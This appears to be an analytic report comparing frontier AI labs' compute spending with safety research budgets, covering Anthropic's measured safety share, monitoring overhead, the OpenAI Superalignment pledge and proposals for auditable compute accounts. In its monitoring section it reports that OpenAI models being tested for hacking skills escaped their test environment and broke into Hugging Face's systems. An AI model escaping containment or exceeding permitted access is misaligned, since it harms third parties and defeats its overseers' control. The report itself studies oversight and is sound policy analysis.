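Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI division 1.00 million, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.62 million. The total for the five developers Epoch AI covers is about 6.1 million. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents chips to other companies. Google DeepMind's 90% interval is 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

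There are no comparable spending figures for the last three, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures give a rough cost per chip. OpenAI's 2025 bill was about $9,400 for each H100-equivalent it had at the end of the year, and Anthropic's was about $6,200. At those rates, the 3.2 million H100-equivalents of those three would have cost $20 billion to $30 billion. Adding the $23.6 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent gives a total of $43 billion to $54 billion, or about $50 billion.

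That number could easily be wrong by a third. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that they or their parent companies own, so they don't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. And a company that installed most of its chips in December would have a large year-end count but a small bill for the year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, or 12 million if new chips take six months to install instead of three. These totals imply that the five labs had between 38% and 51% of the world's AI compute. The rest was probably used by smaller language-model companies and for image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems.

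Data-centre construction is a poor measure of frontier AI spending because much of it pays for chips that no frontier company uses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecasts that the largest cloud companies will make nearly $700 billion of capital investment in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this investment is growing by about 70% a year, so the 2025 figure was probably about $410 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports $140.6 billion for the last quarter of 2025, which implies about $465 billion for the year at the same growth rate. This second estimate may be higher because it covers a slightly different set of firms.

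### The ratios for 2025

Technical safety research outside the AI companies cost between $100 million and $250 million in 2025, with a central estimate of $150 million. The table shows each total divided by that spending.

| AI spending in 2025 | Amount | Dollars per dollar of outside safety research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs | $0.8B | 5 | 3–8 |
| Anthropic's compute outside paying customers | At least $4.5B | 30 | 18–45 |
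| Anthropic's compute | $7.3B | 49 | 29–73 |
| OpenAI's research compute | $8B | 53 | 32–80 |
| OpenAI's compute | $16.3B | 110 | 65–160 |
| Research compute of five companies | $25B | 170 | 100–250 |
| Compute of five companies | $50B | 330 | 200–500 |
| Construction by large technology firms | $410B | 2,700 | 1,600–4,100 |

The ranges reflect only uncertainty about safety spending. Two of the amounts also depend on simple assumptions: that final runs again took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, and that the five companies together used half of their compute for research. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and Anthropic probably used a larger share, but there is no similar estimate for the other three.

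The research compute of the five companies is the most useful total for a funder comparing outside safety research with the effort to build stronger models. It excludes the cost of serving customers and covers every frontier company for which there are estimates. By this measure, the companies spent about $170 on research compute for every dollar that outside researchers spent on safety.

### How a ratio reaches 10,000 to 1

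Using the table's figures, OpenAI's whole compute bill is enough to reach a ratio of 100 to 1. The ratio falls short of 10,000 to 1 even with a wide definition of AI spending. Dividing all 2025 construction spending by $80 million, the lowest estimate for alignment research alone, gives between 5,000 and 6,000 to 1.

The gap closes if the two spending figures come from different years. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that AI capital investment would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. Dividing that by the low estimate of $100 million for safety research in 2025 gives 10,000 to 1. Both numbers are defensible, but they are for different years, and spending on both sides is growing quickly. The same problem can arise even when both figures are for the same year. Anthropic's annualized compute spending was $13.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and nearly $40 billion in the third. An analyst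 could use either as "2026 spending" and get ratios that differ by a factor of about three.

Construction spending also isn't directly comparable to an annual research budget, because a firm can use a data centre for several years, while a nonprofit has to pay its researchers again each year. If the buildings and chips lasted five years on average, $410 billion of construction would correspond to about $80 billion a year of use. Axios notes that some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity or to maintaining existing systems. Adding construction to the AI companies' compute bills would also count some chips twice, because Amazon builds data centres and rents them to Anthropic.

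Long-term contracts can produce even more misleading ratios. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's compute commitments total nearly $900 billion, which is 6,000 times what outside safety researchers spent in 2025. But the contracts extend to 2045, and Anthropic can cancel some of them. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity.

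Comparing one company with a whole field, by contrast, makes the imbalance look smaller than it is. Dividing OpenAI's compute by the spending of every outside safety organisation gives 110 to 1, which leaves out Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The ratio is fine as a statement about OpenAI but misleading as a description of AI development as a whole.

### What the ratio leaves out

Even the 170 to 1 figure compares different kinds of spending. Outside safety spending includes salaries, offices and compute, while the frontier figure includes only compute. At Anthropic, compute made up 58% of operating expenses in 2025. Epoch AI tried to separate out staff costs at three companies but could not do so for Anthropic, so outsiders can't add its capability researchers' salaries to the total with much confidence. Including those salaries would raise the ratio.

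Counting the companies' own safety research would lower the ratio, perhaps by a lot. Anthropic estimates that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. If that held for the whole first half of the year, and all of the $5.93 billion went to research, the company spent about $360 million on safety compute in six months. That is more than the highest estimate of what everyone outside the companies spent on technical safety research in 2025, and within the $200 million to $500 million they will probably spend in all of 2026. Because the ratio counts only outside safety spending, it shows how small the independent field is compared with frontier research, but not how much safety research the world does.

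The new philanthropic money may not be closing the gap. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. Grant commitments to outside technical research are also on course to triple, from about $245 million to about $750 million, so OpenAI's compute spending would be roughly 65 times those commitments in both years. But the ratio of OpenAI's compute spending alone to what grant recipients actually spend in the year is likely to rise, from about 110 to 1 in 2025 to between 100 and 250 to 1 in 2026.

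## Measuring the safety share of compute inside a company

A company's accounts show what it paid for compute, and sometimes how much of that went to serving customers, but not what the research compute was for. To find that out, someone with access to the company's records has to go through the jobs that ran on its chips and decide which were safety research. In September 2026 Anthropic published the results of doing this for one week.

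### Anthropic's figures for July 2026

In a sample that ran from 13 to 20 July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae.

Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, which concerns research led by AI. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company says Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, while a human supervises. By that standard, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August. In more than 90% of cases, it did at least large chunks of the work under close human direction.

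News reports differ on what the 12% means. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI went to safety, as do Infobae and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all research compute, which would not show how much of that work concerned safety. Soni's reading is much better supported, and Ghaffary's range of 6% to 12% makes sense only if both figures are safety shares.

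On Soni's reading, AI can't have led more than about half of Anthropic's research, measured by compute. If AI-led research took a fraction *a* of research compute, then AI-led safety work took 12% × *a*, and this can't be more than the 6% that went to safety altogether. The safety share of the remaining research is

(6% − 12% × *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*).

Safety's share of the remaining research compute was 4% if AI led a quarter of the research by compute, and 5.3% if AI led a tenth. Anthropic's 26% can't simply replace *a*, because it measures work rather than compute and comes from a different month.

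The 12% could reflect who leads the large training runs, rather than automation favouring safety research. If people still lead most of these runs, AI-led research excludes some of the biggest users of compute, and safety makes up a larger fraction of what is left. This could happen even if agents had no special aptitude for safety work and received no more safety assignments than human researchers.

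A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety research uses 6,000 of a company's 100,000 research chips, and a new training run then takes over another 50,000 chips that had been serving customers. The safety share falls from 6% to 4% until the run ends, even though the safety teams still have 6,000 chips. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly, so later figures should show whether July was typical.

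So far Anthropic has done the measuring itself. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor figures like these. It expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow frontier development together.

### Work that helps both safety and capability

When compute advances safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work, and according to Soni it calls its figures conservative for this reason. But a project that helps safety slightly more than capability would presumably count entirely as safety, so some of the 6% may also have made Claude more capable. Classifying projects also requires judgment. A method that makes a model follow long instructions more reliably helps both alignment researchers and paying customers, and reasonable people could disagree about which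 benefit is larger.

The rule's effect depends on how much research falls into the tied category. The table starts from Anthropic's 6% and shows what the safety share would be under other rules, for four assumed amounts of tied work.

| Tied work, as a share of research compute | Ties count as capability | Ties split in half | Ties count as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| 5% | 6% | 8.5% | 11% |
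| 10% | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 20% | 6% | 16% | 26% |

If a tenth of Anthropic's research compute went to tied work, the company could have reported a safety share of 16% for that week instead of 6% just by counting the tied work as safety.

A stricter rule would lower the share. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. If half of Anthropic's safety compute had such an effect, its safety share would fall to 3% under their rule.

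So Anthropic's 6% probably underestimates all the research that helps safety and overestimates the research that helps only safety. A rival that reported 10% might be doing more safety research than Anthropic or might just be counting dual-purpose work differently. Similarly, nobody can check a company's promise to spend a fixed share of its compute on safety until the company has said how it counts that work.

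### Monitoring is a separate cost

Companies also spend compute on monitoring their models. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it won't pass this cost on to customers.

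The 20% is relative to the compute that the monitoring system covers, not to all of OpenAI's compute. If the system covers a tenth of the company's compute, it adds 2% to the total. If it covers half, it adds 10%, and monitoring then accounts for about 9% of the enlarged total. Even if the system covered everything, monitoring would make up 17% of compute, because the overhead itself increases the total.

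Monitoring is useful for flagging or blocking some of what models do, but safety research is supposed to produce methods and knowledge that will still help with the next model. A company that doubles the number of agents working on capability research needs roughly twice as much monitoring. If it counts that monitoring as safety research, its reported safety compute will rise even if its safety researchers run no extra experiments.

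In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. According to Soni, the company screened every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 that month. A separate monitor checks records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further analysis, Infobae reports. This checking takes compute, but very little of it would help anyone learn how to build a model that needs less checking.

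Dean and Larsen count misuse monitoring separately from safety research. In an example of the accounts they would like companies to publish, 4% of a company's compute runs classifiers that look for misuse, and another 4% goes to research with little effect on capability. Counting both as safety research would give 8%, twice the correct figure.

### What 6% is worth in dollars

Anthropic hasn't given a dollar figure for its safety research. Applying the 6% to Tom's Hardware's estimate of $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 gives about $360 million.

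This estimate assumes that the week in July was typical of the previous six months and that nearly all of the money went to research, although some of it paid for Anthropic's staff to use Claude for other work. It also assumes that safety research costs as much per unit of compute as other research, which may be wrong if safety teams tend to use older, cheaper chips. The result also depends on how Anthropic classified dual-purpose work.

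The next table varies two of these assumptions. In the low case, a quarter of the $5.93 billion was not for research, and half of the safety work doesn't count because it also helped capability. In the high case, free access to Claude cost nothing, so all the compute that did not serve paying customers went to research. The high case also adds tied work worth 5% of research compute to the safety total.

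| First half of 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.4B | $5.9B | $6.6B |
| Safety share | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Safety compute | $130M | $360M | $720M |

Technical safety research outside the AI companies will probably cost $100 million to $250 million per half-year in 2026, if spending is even across the year. The central estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute is 1.4 to 3.6 times that. In the low case, Anthropic spends about as much on safety compute as the whole outside field spends on research. The outside figure already includes salaries and Anthropic's does not, so adding the pay of its safety researchers would widen the gap.

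The amount for the full year is probably much larger. Anthropic's total compute bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which includes the measured week. If two thirds of that went to research, the 6% for safety came to about $400 million in three months. If the fourth quarter is similar, the total for 2026 will be around $1.2 billion. The low and high assumptions give a full-year range of about $0.4 billion to $2.3 billion. Part of the increase since the spring reflects higher prices for short-term compute, so the number of chips available to safety researchers has grown less than the spending on them.

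A reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for internal spending on safety research in 2026 is $1 billion. That is close to the upper estimate of $1.2 billion for what all outside funders will commit to technical safety research that year, and two to five times what outside researchers will probably spend. A foundation that looks only at grants will therefore miss a large part of the world's safety research.

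The 6% should not be applied to the whole industry, because a week at Anthropic in 2026 is poor evidence about how Meta or Google divided its compute a year earlier. Applying it to the roughly $25 billion that the five largest developers spent on research compute in 2025 would give $1.5 billion, ten times the central estimate for outside research.

### Accounts that an outsider could check

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants the government to regulate how companies divide their compute. Its *How to pace the US frontier* considers an alternative in which restrictions depend on how risky each company's work is. The group thinks a well-implemented version would be ideal, but judgements of risk are subjective, so the system would work less well under a malicious or incompetent government. Chip-hours are easier to measure than risk, but a rule about compute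 allocation would still need much better records of compute use than a percentage from one week.

The workload log that Dean and Larsen propose could supply these accounts. For a research job, the entry would record who ran it, when, on what type of chip, and with what code and data. It would also link to any agents or further jobs that the job started, so that an auditor could trace automated work back to the person or agent that began it. For inference, the entry would record which model ran, how many tokens (pieces of text) it processed, and usually the transcript. The log would hold less detail for customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping transcripts.

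The company would then convert all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. This can change the safety share greatly. Suppose safety teams use 10,000 hours on H100s, and everyone else uses 90,000 hours on GB200s, which are about 2.5 times as powerful. Safety's share is 10% of the chip-hours but only about 4% of the computing power. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion rates so that readers could recalculate the share with different rates.

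Next, AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would also estimate how much compute sat idle, because some chips are spares, some are broken, and some are in new racks that nobody has started using. In Dean and Larsen's example, the result looks like this:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
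| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |

In this invented example, the "other research" is 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute, so the percentage depends on which total is used. Neither figure is quite the safety share, because the category includes any research with little effect on capability. A study of how customers use a chatbot might count without making anything safer. A funder who wanted to know the safety share would need the company to divide the category further.

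Dean and Larsen suggest that each company publish its accounts every two weeks or so, along with its methods, known mistakes and an estimated error rate. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category really belonged in it, the chance that 30 independent draws would include none of the misclassified work is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth were misclassified, the chance would be 55%. The sample would usually reveal large errors but could easily miss small ones, and it would only work if readers could tell from a description what a project was really for.

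A third-party auditor would check the whole report. Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish it where false statements can be punished. Companies would start by including it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later move it to financial disclosures or report under a dedicated regulation. Executives who could be liable for the numbers would have a strong reason to check them before publishing them.

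Any such system can be gamed, and Dean and Larsen say their basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under heavy pressure to cheat. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a test result. The system would be far better at verifying a large cut in capability research than at measuring a small safety budget. In their example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and a 6% error could hardly hide whether that had happened. But if 6% of all compute could be in the wrong category, a company that reported 4% for other research might be doing none, or as much as 10%.

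Accounting rules can also change how much safety work a company does. If safety tests count towards a limit on compute, a company can stay under the limit by testing less, but if they are exempt, it has a reason to call more of its work safety testing. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards, which aim to count development compute in a way that is practical and hard to game without discouraging companies from managing risk responsibly. The paper does not recommend any particular limit.

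### Publications and staff

Without compute figures, some observers look at what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examines 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. It uses a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the publication is about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounds each safety probability to yes or no and fits a trend for each company.

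The safety share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic. The author was surprised by the result for Anthropic and concluded that its reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023. Titles are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the author acknowledges that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more.

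The method also loses information by rounding. If ten titles each have a 40% chance of being about safety, about four of them probably are, but the method counts none. The samples are small too. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year, and if half of a company's output were about safety, chance alone could easily move the share in a sample of 17 by 20 percentage points. The companies aren't directly comparable either, because a paper in an index differs from a post on a company's front page.

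The author thinks the method's biggest fault is that it counts every publication equally. This makes it particularly unsuitable for estimating compute, because a short essay has the same weight as a study that used thousands of chips. Secrecy can also distort the result, because a company that stops publishing its capability research to protect it from competitors will appear to be turning towards safety.

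The share of staff is a better guide, because it at least measures something the company pays for. It also captures theoretical work that uses almost no compute. But the share depends on which employees are counted in the total. If a company has 1,500 employees, including 500 researchers, and 50 of the researchers work on safety, its safety share is 10% of researchers or about 3% of employees. Many engineers also split their time between safety and other work, and job titles rarely show the split.

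A headcount also misses the research that AI agents do. Adding agents to the count would be a poor fix because they start and stop constantly and some use far more compute than others. Anthropic's 12% avoids this problem by measuring the compute that AI-led research uses, and it is probably the closest available equivalent to a staff share for AI researchers.

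## Commitments to a fixed safety share, and whether they were kept

OpenAI's July 2023 promise of compute for alignment research was narrower than many people understood; they took it to be a fifth of the company's compute. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find a way of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its plan depended on compute. According to the South China Morning Post, the team wanted to build an AI system as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale.

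OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The 20% was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and the four years run until July 2027. Any work on aligning superintelligence could count, because OpenAI expected many teams besides its new one to contribute. Nobody outside the company was responsible for checking whether it kept the commitment.

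### What a fifth of 2023's compute amounts to

Even the total was easy to misread. The Decoder described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had at the time. But the South China Morning Post said it was a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include everything the company would buy by 2027.

These readings differ greatly because OpenAI grew so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The table shows how many H100-equivalents alignment would get under each reading, and what share of OpenAI's capacity that would be.

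| Reading of the pledge | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, for all four years | 20,600 (20%) | 20,600 (5.3%) | 20,600 (1.2%) |
| A fifth of one year's use of those chips, spread over four years | 5,150 (5%) | 5,150 (1.3%) | 5,150 (0.3%) |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has | 20,600 (20%) | 77,200 (20%) | 340,000 (20%) |

The wording fits the first row best, so by the end of 2025 the promised compute, originally a fifth of OpenAI's capacity, was about 1% of it. The starting figure is approximate because OpenAI probably had fewer chips in July 2023 than in December, but "secured" might also include chips it had ordered but not yet received.

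It was still a lot of compute for alignment research. At $2.25 per chip-hour, 20,600 H100s cost about $400 million a year, more than the highest estimate of 2025 spending on all technical safety research outside the AI companies.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team had never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

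OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. According to Kahn's sources, managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though its total compute was far below the promised level. One source said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

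The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman then returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

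OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, who had written that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach based more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not dispute the shortage or explain what happened to the 20%.

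The sources were anonymous, but six of them agreed on the main point and Leike complained of a shortage under his own name, so the team probably didn't get the compute. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to settle, because it promised the compute to the problem rather than to one team, and the four years aren't over. On the table's first reading, OpenAI promised 20,600 chips for four years, or 82,400 chip-years. That is less than 5% of what its end-of-2025 chips could do in one year, so the company could still deliver the whole amount before the deadline.

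Delivering the compute that late would defeat much of its purpose, because the team that was meant to use it no longer exists and OpenAI has since trained several generations of stronger models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had also fallen, from about 30 to about 16.

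### A third of budgets, and minimum shares

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors made a much larger demand in *Science*, which Gan summarises as a call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The call did not commit any company, so none has to report whether it complies.

A share of a budget covers salaries as well as chips, so a company can choose how to divide the safety share between them. The invented company with a research budget of $3 billion spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on chips. It could reach a third by giving safety half of its researchers and a quarter of its chips, or a fifth of its researchers and 40% of its chips. "Ethical use" also widens the category beyond safety research. A study of whether hiring software treats applicants fairly would presumably count, though it has little to do with alignment.

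The AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. It would also limit which models companies may use for research and cap risk each month.

The minimum for customers determines where extra safety compute comes from. In Gan's model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. If a government required only that safety get 15%, the company could take the extra 10 points from customers and develop new models as quickly as before. If customers also had to keep their 45%, the 10 points would have to come from capability research, so the two minimums together would limit it to 40%.

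Unlike OpenAI's pledge, a minimum share would also provide more compute for safety as the company's total grows. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so the compute available to a safety team with a constant 5% share doubles too. Requiring the research to be transparent would partly address mislabelling, since outsiders could see what a company was counting as safety research. Government officials would do the checking, provided they had adequate records.

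### What companies moved in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both moved resources towards safety in the second half of 2026, but neither promised to keep safety at a particular share.

OpenAI acted first, in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, with the largest planned training run still on hold. Altman told Heath, as quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. He gave no figure for either, and monitoring may account for much of the total, given its 20% overhead on the work it covers.

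Anthropic announced its changes on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

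The first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, so at least part of the move took people away from capability research. But not all of the move went to alignment research. Anthropic is also building restricted computing clusters to stop hackers from stealing its models, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work is valuable, but it protects the company's trade secrets as well as the public.

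All of these announcements describe a *shift*, meaning a change in what safety receives. A pledge such as the AI Futures Project's minimum concerns a *level*, meaning the share that safety has at a given time. The level after a shift depends on where the company started:

new level = old level + shift.

Moving 5% of a company's compute to safety could raise safety's share from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 20%. At a company with 1,000 researchers, 200 of them in safety, moving another 100 to safety would raise its share of researchers from 20% to 30%. At a company with 4,000 researchers and the same 200 in safety, the share would rise from 5% to 7.5%.

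Safety's share of computing can also fall back without anyone cutting safety research. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips doubles its safety research from 5,000 chips to 10,000. Six months later it has 200,000 chips, and all the new ones have gone to customers and capability research, so safety's share is back to 5%. Similarly, the six-week training delay did not necessarily raise safety's share, because the chips reserved for the postponed run could have been used for safety research, customers or other capability experiments.

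Both companies now emphasise conditions for developing models more than the amount of resources they commit to safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development, with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour required throughout training. Anthropic likewise raised the standards it must meet before training its next model. A company can't meet such a condition by relabelling compute, but it can misjudge whether a model has passed. At OpenAI, the bodies that may review these decisions are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

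### The case for a fixed share

The Superalignment team's experience is the best argument for fixing a share and enforcing it. The team's compute was up for discussion every quarter, and Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win those discussions. When he stopped taking part, nobody on the team could replace him. If the team had been entitled to a set amount, it would have depended less on who was in favour with the chief executive.

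Another reason is that leaders change their minds. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman defending his shifting commitments on the grounds that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, while AI changes extremely quickly. That is a reasonable defence of changing a research plan, but it is less reassuring to a safety researcher deciding whether to start an experiment that needs compute for two years.

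Fixing the share early may also cost little. In the cases Gan tests, it is expensive only if safety research also advances capability.

### Relabelling, waste and falling behind

A company required to spend 10% on safety can relabel existing projects as safety work until they add up to 10%. thezvi argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people determined to game a rule will always find a way, so rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture, though he still wants rules and laws as well. Clear definitions and audits of job records would make relabelling harder, but they would help less when the safety share is small.

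A fixed share could also force a company to spend compute that its researchers can't use well. If OpenAI had given 20,600 H100s to the 25 people on the Superalignment team, each would have had more than 800 chips, worth about $16 million a year, and some might well have sat idle. But the team was asking for more compute and being refused, so its actual problem was a shortage. A pledge can allow for slow periods by letting a company carry unused chip-hours into the next quarter or lend them to outside researchers.

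The most serious objection is that a company that keeps its promise may fall behind one that made no promise. In August, PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's push to go faster. thezvi thinks stronger competition from Google and Meta could complicate any agreement to slow down. Amodei considers even six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind.

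The size of the loss depends on the size of the share. Suppose a company gives safety 6% of its research compute, as Anthropic did in July, and doubles that to 12% entirely at the expense of capability research. Capability research falls from 94% to 88%. If total compute doubles every six months, growth makes up the difference in

6 months × log₂(94 ÷ 88) ≈ 0.6 months,

or about 17 days. Going from 6% to a third would take about three months to make up. So Anthropic could double its safety share for less than half of the delay it has just accepted, while Bengio's one-third might cost a company its lead. The calculation ignores any benefit from safety research that also improves the model, which would reduce the loss.

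A rule that applied to every company would remove much of this disadvantage, at least within one country. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls for international coordination as well as stronger safeguards. Amodei wants legislation too, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The five principles of Amodei's proposed law, as Mathur lists them, include independent testing and measures to control the pace of development, but no minimum share for safety.

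### Can anyone check the pledge?

Leike complained publicly about compute only as he left, ten months after the pledge. The public then learned how far the team's compute had fallen short of the 20% because other people spoke anonymously. Some of them feared losing their OpenAI shares. Kahn reports that the company made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing their equity. Altman said the company had never enforced that clause and was changing its paperwork. Even if the clause was never enforced, the public shouldn't have to rely on employees taking such a risk to find out whether a pledge was kept.

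Outsiders still had little access in 2026. In WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, said that everyone relies on developers to investigate incidents with AI agents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that developers had done neither in recent incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Those evaluators could also check a compute pledge if the companies let them see the records and publish what they find.

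A pledge is checkable if two outsiders with the same records would reach the same verdict on a date known in advance. For that, it has to answer five questions:

1. What is the share a share of, in what unit, and does that total grow with the company?
2. What was the level before the pledge?
3. When does the pledge begin and end, and how much is due in each quarter or year?
4. Which work counts, and how does the company classify monitoring, security and research that also advances capability?
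5. Who outside the company can see the records and publish a verdict without its permission?

| Commitment or proposal | Total | Period | What counts | Outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, no yearly amounts | Superintelligence alignment, by any team | None |
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024: at least a third | Research and development budgets | Open-ended | Safety and ethical use | None |
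| AI Futures Project, 2026: minimum shares | A company's compute | While the rule is in force | Transparent safety research; customers separately | Government |
| OpenAI, August 2026: "a lot of compute" | Not stated | Not stated | Alignment research and monitoring | None |
| Anthropic, November 2026: over 100 more staff | Not stated | Not stated | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | None |

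Only the AI Futures Project's proposal includes an outside checker, and it isn't in force. A company could write a checkable pledge in a few lines. It might promise to devote at least 10% of its research compute, up from 6%, to alignment, interpretability and safety evaluations in every quarter of 2027 and 2028. It would measure this in H100-equivalent hours, exclude monitoring and security, and classify a project as capability research if it helps capability at least as much as safety. An outside auditor with access to the job records would publish the result within 60 days of the end of each quarter. If OpenAI had made its 2023 promise in this form, the first report would have been due by the end of November 2023, more than five months before the company disbanded the team.

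## Working out how large the safety share should be

The pledges and proposals so far use round numbers such as a fifth, a tenth or a third, which look more like signals of seriousness than the results of a calculation. Economists would start from the marginal rule that safety spending should rise until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, because money beyond that point does more good elsewhere. The expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would do.

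### Spending until the last dollar saves a dollar

To apply the rule, a funder has to guess how quickly risk falls as spending rises. Suppose research can remove an expected loss of *R* in total, and each extra dollar removes a constant fraction of whatever is left. After the funder has spent *x*, the removable loss still left is

*R* × e^(−*x*/*k*),

where *k* is the amount of money that removes the first 63%. The next dollar saves (*R* ÷ *k*) × e^(−*x*/*k*) dollars. Setting that equal to one gives

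best spending = *k* × ln(*R* ÷ *k*),

or zero if *k* is larger than *R*.

For example, a catastrophe might do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's output. If research could lower its probability by one percentage point, *R* would be $1 trillion. The table shows the best total spending under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | *R* | *k* | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
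| None | $1T | $10B | $46B |
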